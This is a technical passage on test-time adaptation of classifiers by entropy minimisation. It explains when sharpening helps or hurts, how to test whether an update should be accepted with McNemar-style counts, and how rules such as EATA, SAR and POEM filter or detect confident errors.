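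An update to shared parameters could still correct such errors, as happened when Press and colleagues adapted an image classifier using only images it had misclassified. Piórczyński and colleagues argue that multiple-choice questions don't allow this because an answer letter has no fixed meaning. In an image classifier, the "dog" logit refers to dogs in every photograph, so successive photographs provide repeated evidence about the same boundary. By contrast, "A" might stand for "red" in a question about a traffic light and for "two lanes" in the next question. Making the model more certain of "A" on one question gives no evidence about whether "A" is right on another. The number of options also varies between questions.

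The argument is strong for the answer letters but does not cover everything that questions share. Every image has the same kind of noise, so updating the visual encoder might compensate for it. A shared correction recovered little in the main experiments, which makes this less likely, but those experiments used objectives other than entropy. The argument is also weaker for models that answer in words, because "dog" keeps much the same meaning from one question to the next.

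### When sharpening helps

The results on mathematics and on corrupted images are compatible, because sharpening depends on which answer already leads. Suppose that a model samples answers to 100 questions with two options each, and that the more probable option always has a probability of 0.7. Complete sharpening makes the model always give that option:

| Questions on which the right answer leads | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy after sharpening |
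|---|---|---|
| 80 | 62% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 42% | 30% |

Average accuracy does not determine how often a model's most probable reasoning is sound. A model that samples many steps from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can often fail on a problem even when its most probable reasoning is sound, and sharpening can remove such errors. This may be why adaptive temperature and EM-INF helped even Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only a fifth of the mathematics problems.

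Noise on an image has a different effect because it changes which answer is most probable. If the model already gives its most probable letter, sharpening has no sampling errors to remove, so accuracy stays the same and the model only becomes more confident in the 168 new errors.

The benefit of methods that change the weights also depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues trained a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 to lower its own entropy on unlabelled problems, and its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, close to the 43.9% from training with labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points, while training with labels raised it by 6. Some of the gain on Qwen may come from better formatting, since *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports that such models start with very low scores partly because they don't follow instructions. *One-shot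 Entropy Minimization* (2025) found improvements within ten training steps, but lowering the entropy further after that could make reasoning worse.

The evidence for harm on corrupted images is narrower than the evidence for gains on mathematics. It comes from one small model, one benchmark and one type of noise, and it measures the signal without testing a method that uses it. But the gains on mathematics are also small at equal compute, and simple temperature scaling often matches them. Agarwal and colleagues found no useful gain from entropy training in predicting a particular person's values, where accuracy started at 65.9% and reached at most 66.3%. They suggest that the model's confidence on this task reflects general patterns in its training data, which may not fit the individual.

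## How can one test whether an update should be accepted?

Sharpening improved results on mathematics problems, but on noisy images it would only have made wrong answers more confident. Published averages therefore can't show whether an update will help a particular classifier under particular conditions. Anyone with the classifier and a labelled sample from those conditions can test the update directly.

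### Counting the predictions that change

The test has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled sample into a tuning part and a test part.
2. Run the original classifier on the tuning part, store each prediction and its entropy, and measure accuracy within bands of entropy. If low-entropy predictions are no more accurate than the others, there is little reason to go on.
3. Try several step sizes and numbers of steps on the tuning part, including no update at all, and choose one setting.
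4. Run the original and the updated classifier on the test part, and count the predictions that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
5. Among the predictions that stay wrong, measure how much the confidence rises.

Suppose the test part has 1,000 images in ten classes, and the original classifier gets 700 right:

| Entropy before the update | Images | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
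|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 400 | 364 (91%) | 4 | 9 | 359 (90%) |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 350 | 231 (66%) | 16 | 10 | 237 (68%) |
| Above 1.2 | 250 | 105 (42%) | 20 | 6 | 119 (48%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 40 | 25 | 715 (71.5%) |

The update corrects 40 predictions and makes 25 correct ones wrong, a gain of 1.5 points. The other 935 images do not show which version is more accurate. If the update had no real effect on accuracy, each of the 65 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The difference between the two counts would then average zero, with a standard error of √65, or about 8. The observed difference of 15 is 1.86 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the gain is not established. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to +3.1 points.

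This calculation is McNemar's test. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 0.8, because both versions classified the same images. The test result depends on the number of changes as well as the gain. If the update had corrected 20 images and spoiled 5, the difference would still be 15 images, but the standard error would be 5 images, which would establish the gain. At the rates in the table, a sample needs about 2,300 images for an 80% chance of establishing the gain.

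A user might also weigh the two kinds of change differently. If spoiling a correct answer does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, the balance is 40 − 50 = −10, and the update fails even if the gain in accuracy is real.

One possible rule is to use the new answer only where the original entropy was above 1.2, since 14 of the 15 extra correct answers came from that band. But this rule is based on the current sample, so it needs to be tested on a new one.

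Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence on the 260 images that stay wrong. If 30 of them had a top probability above 0.9 before the update and 95 do afterwards, the 15 extra correct answers come with 65 more confident errors among these images. The *Brier loss* reflects both changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) defines it as half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. If a two-class classifier's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.60 to 0.99, its Brier loss rises from 0.36 to 0.98.

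### Ways the count can mislead

Choosing a setting and testing it on the same images exaggerates the gain. If 20 settings have no effect and their results are independent, each with a standard error of 8 images, the best of them will still show a gain of about 15 images on average, as large as the gain in the example. Real settings give related results, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. ELaTTA lost all its gain after two more search rounds, so the choice of setting can matter a lot.

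The standard error also assumes that predictions for different images change independently. When images share an update, one bad step can spoil many predictions at once. A safer check divides the test part into several separate streams, restores the original parameters before each one, and looks at whether the gain recurs. It is also worth trying different random seeds, since DeYO's accuracy on zoom blur varied by 12 points between seeds.

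Test images should arrive in the order and batch sizes expected in use, because a shuffled sample can miss failures that depend on order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested an update that re-estimates normalisation statistics and averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image. On PACS, the update worked well when the image styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. When the images arrived sorted by class, the updated network's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network.

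More labels do not fix an unrepresentative sample. If the updated predictions are really 1.5 points better but the sample makes them look 0.5 points worse, collecting more labels in the same way makes it more likely that the update will be wrongly rejected.

### A few labels for each batch

An update can help on some batches and do harm on others, so Zhang and colleagues also make the decision batch by batch. Their simplest rule compares the original and the updated predictions on a few labelled images. It accepts the update only if the updated version makes fewer errors, and a tie keeps the original. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

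| Dataset | Always update | Update when the labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 | +0.6 |

On PACS, the rule used three labels per batch, for the images where the two versions' probabilities differed most. Excluding the labelled images, the gain was 1.8 points, compared with 0.9 when the images to label were chosen at random. On ImageNet-C, where the update usually helped, the rule lost more than half of the update's gain. Not all of these updates worked by lowering entropy, but the rule can be applied to any update because it only compares predictions.

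### Filtering by entropy: EATA and SAR

Without labels, a common substitute is to let only low-entropy images drive the update. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced EATA, which skips every image whose entropy is above

E₀ = 0.4 ln C

where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, E₀ is 2.76, which is generous. A prediction spread evenly over 15 classes has an entropy of 2.71 and passes. EATA multiplies the loss of each remaining image by exp(E₀ − H), so an image with zero entropy gets almost 16 times the weight of one at the threshold. Its similarity rule, which skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones, has a limit of 0.05 on ImageNet but 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10 test, in which EATA was inactive, seems to have used the ImageNet value.

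On ImageNet-C with severe Gaussian noise, the entropy rule reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%. The similarity rule reduced it to 65.0% and left only 19,121 of the 50,000 images contributing to updates. Leaving out uncertain images therefore helps, but the predictions for the remaining images are often wrong. Selection figures from Nguyen and colleagues imply that the predictions EATA selected were correct 68% of the time on ColoredMNIST, 60% on ImageNet-C and 49% on Office-Home.

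SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, uses the same threshold without the weights and adds two protections. The first is a *sharpness-aware* step, which moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the starting parameters. This favours parameter regions where the entropy changes slowly, so that one misleading image does less harm. The second protection restores the original parameters when the running average of the entropy becomes very low, a sign of collapse.

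Plain entropy minimisation reached 47.6% accuracy on ViT-Base with images in class order. The threshold raised this to 53.1%, the sharpness-aware step to 54.5% and the recovery rule to 58.2%. The recovery rule's gain came from snow and frost, where the network had collapsed. The rule would miss a network that is often confidently wrong but has a normal average entropy.

SAR's successor, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), keeps the threshold and adds penalties on the network's features to prevent collapse. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues argue that skipping images slows the first stage of adaptation, makes the result depend on image order and can neglect some classes, so they give uncertain images less weight instead of dropping them. Both methods still accept confident errors. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), an extension of EATA, a consistency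 loss alone reached 65.6% accuracy. Adding image selection and two other components raised accuracy only to 65.9%, but cut the number of backward passes by about a third.

### Agreement between altered copies

Another rule is to classify several altered copies of the image, such as crops and mirror images, and accept a new label only if most copies get it too. This catches predictions that depend on details the alterations change, but it misses errors caused by details that remain in the copies. For example, a landbird over water is still over water in the mirror image, so the classifier can give every copy the same wrong label. DeYO's shape check was designed for such errors.

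Nguyen and colleagues combine the two ideas by counting a prediction as probably right if shuffling the image's patches lowers its probability by more than 0.4 and altering the image's style lowers it by less than 0.7. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions that met both conditions were right and 29% were wrong. In the opposite group, where style mattered and shuffling did not, 82% were wrong.

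Agreement between predictions on altered copies of an input is weaker evidence that the prediction is correct when the update has already optimised for that agreement. After a MEMO update, the predictions will probably agree whether or not they are right, so a check should use alterations that the update did not use.

### A limit on how far the code may move

For updates to a latent code, a user can reject any result that lies too far from the original code. With a linear final layer, it is easy to calculate what such a limit permits. If the code moves by at most δ, the gap between the logits of classes i and j changes by at most

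δ‖w_i − w_j‖

where w_i and w_j are the two class vectors. Suppose that dog leads cat by 6, that the two vectors are a distance of 2 apart, and that δ is 2. The gap can change by at most 4, so dog stays ahead of cat.

That protects a confident correct answer from the update. If the animal is a cat, it also protects the wrong answer, and the update can still widen dog's lead to 10. When an image is ambiguous, the limit allows changes toward either class, as when δ-CLUE turned one ambiguous digit into both a 7 and a 9. The limit can detect an update that has moved far from the original image, but not one that has moved a short way to the wrong class. EATA penalizes parameter changes, most strongly for the parameters that matter most on ordinary images. This limits damage to what the network has already learned but doesn't check individual predictions.

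### Betting on a change in entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) proposes POEM, a method that tries to adapt only when the entropies no longer look as they did under training conditions. It first records the original classifier's entropies on unlabelled images from those conditions. For each new image, it computes u, the share of recorded entropies that are lower than the new image's entropy. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

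POEM then bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after every image by

1 + ε(u − 0.5)

It has to choose ε, a number between −2 and 2, from earlier images only. If the hypothesis is true, no choice of ε increases the wealth on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If ε is 1 and every new image has u = 0.9, the wealth grows by 40% per image and passes 100 at the fourteenth image.

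The bet also determines the update. POEM replaces u with

Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u

and takes the recorded entropy at that rank as the image's target. It then adjusts the normalisation parameters to reduce the squared difference between the current entropy and the target. With ε = 1, an image at rank 0.9 gets a target at rank 0.855, so its entropy should fall slightly. With ε = −1, an image at rank 0.1 gets a target at 0.145, so its entropy should rise. POEM can therefore correct overconfidence, unlike entropy minimisation. When ε is close to zero, the target is close to the current entropy and the network hardly changes.

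On clean ImageNet images, POEM left calibration and parameters almost unchanged, while the entropy-minimising methods tended to worsen calibration. POEM reached 67.4% accuracy with a ViT on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, processing one image at a time, compared with 64.1% for EATA and 51.7% without adaptation. With a ResNet-50, its lead over EATA was only 0.3 points.

The betting test responds to the average of u, so it can miss a shift that makes half the images more certain and the other half less. It also doesn't measure correctness, so if a shift replaces confident correct answers with equally confident errors, the entropies stay the same and nothing prompts POEM to update. A change in class frequencies, on the other hand, can trigger an unnecessary update, as Bar and colleagues acknowledge. And if fog has removed information from the images, entropy should be higher than in training,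 so restoring the old entropy distribution would make the network overconfident.

| Rule | What it detects | Confident errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | Uncertain predictions | All of them |
| Agreement between altered copies | Predictions that depend on the altered details | Those based on a misleading feature that survives in the copies |
| Limit on the code's movement | Updates that move far from the original | Those that were already wrong, or became wrong after a short move |
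| Betting test | A change in the average rank of the entropies | Those whose entropies resemble ordinary ones |

### Keeping the original, referring the case or giving no answer

If the labelled test doesn't establish a gain, it is sensible to keep the original classifier by default. This applies most strongly to updates that persist, and Niu and colleagues advise in their survey against persistent, high-capacity updates when feedback or the means of recovery is weak. If the test does establish a gain but the update doesn't change the predicted label for a particular input, the system should still report the original probability, unless the new one has been shown to be better calibrated on labelled data.

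Images whose labels change are good candidates for a person to review, because the new label can often be wrong. In the example, suppose that 20 of the 260 images that stay wrong move from one wrong label to another. The update then changes 85 labels. The new label is right for 40 of these images, the old one for 25 and neither for 20. Even if a larger sample confirmed these rates, the new label would be wrong more than half the time when the two versions disagree.

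How many other cases to refer depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a review. If one wrong answer is as bad as 20 reviews, and reviewers are always right, automatic acceptance is better only where the error rate is below 5%. The most certain band in the example has an error rate of 9%, so the user has to use a narrower band or refer everything. The band also needs enough labelled images. Even with no errors, it takes 59 to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

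A human reviewer can't always resolve the case either. If every network in an ensemble is unsure, the image may be ambiguous, and the system should give no answer or ask for another photograph. If the networks are confident but disagree, a reviewer is more likely to help.

Schirmer and colleagues designed an alarm for when an adapted model as a whole becomes unfit for use. It needs labelled images only from the training conditions. The alarm flags predictions whose top probability is low. It estimates a minimum error rate by taking the share of new images that it flags and subtracting the share of training-condition images that were flagged but correctly classified. If these shares are 30% and 8%, the estimated minimum is 22%. If the original error was at most 12% and the user tolerates a rise of 5 points, the alarm sounds because 22% exceeds the 17% limit (ignoring the allowance for sampling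 error).

If the new errors are confident, however, the alarm might flag only 15% of the images. The estimated minimum is then 7%, and the alarm does not go off even if the true error rate is 40%. The method guarantees a limit on false alarms, under an assumption about how often it flags correct predictions, but it does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. It does account for models becoming more confident as they adapt, because it chooses a new flagging threshold for each adapted model using the labelled images.

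### Why the check should use a different signal

After an update designed to lower entropy, low entropy is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Similarly, once POEM has matched the new entropies to the old ones, the match is no longer evidence that accuracy has recovered.

It is better to test an update with signals that it did not optimise, such as labels, the entropy stored before the update, predictions from a separately trained network, and predictions on copies of the input altered in ways the update did not use. The separate network should not share the adapted encoder, because the update could then change both predictions together. A signal is also no longer independent if someone uses it to choose the settings. For example, a user who tries 20 step sizes and keeps the one with the most agreement between altered copies has optimised agreement, even though no gradient step did.
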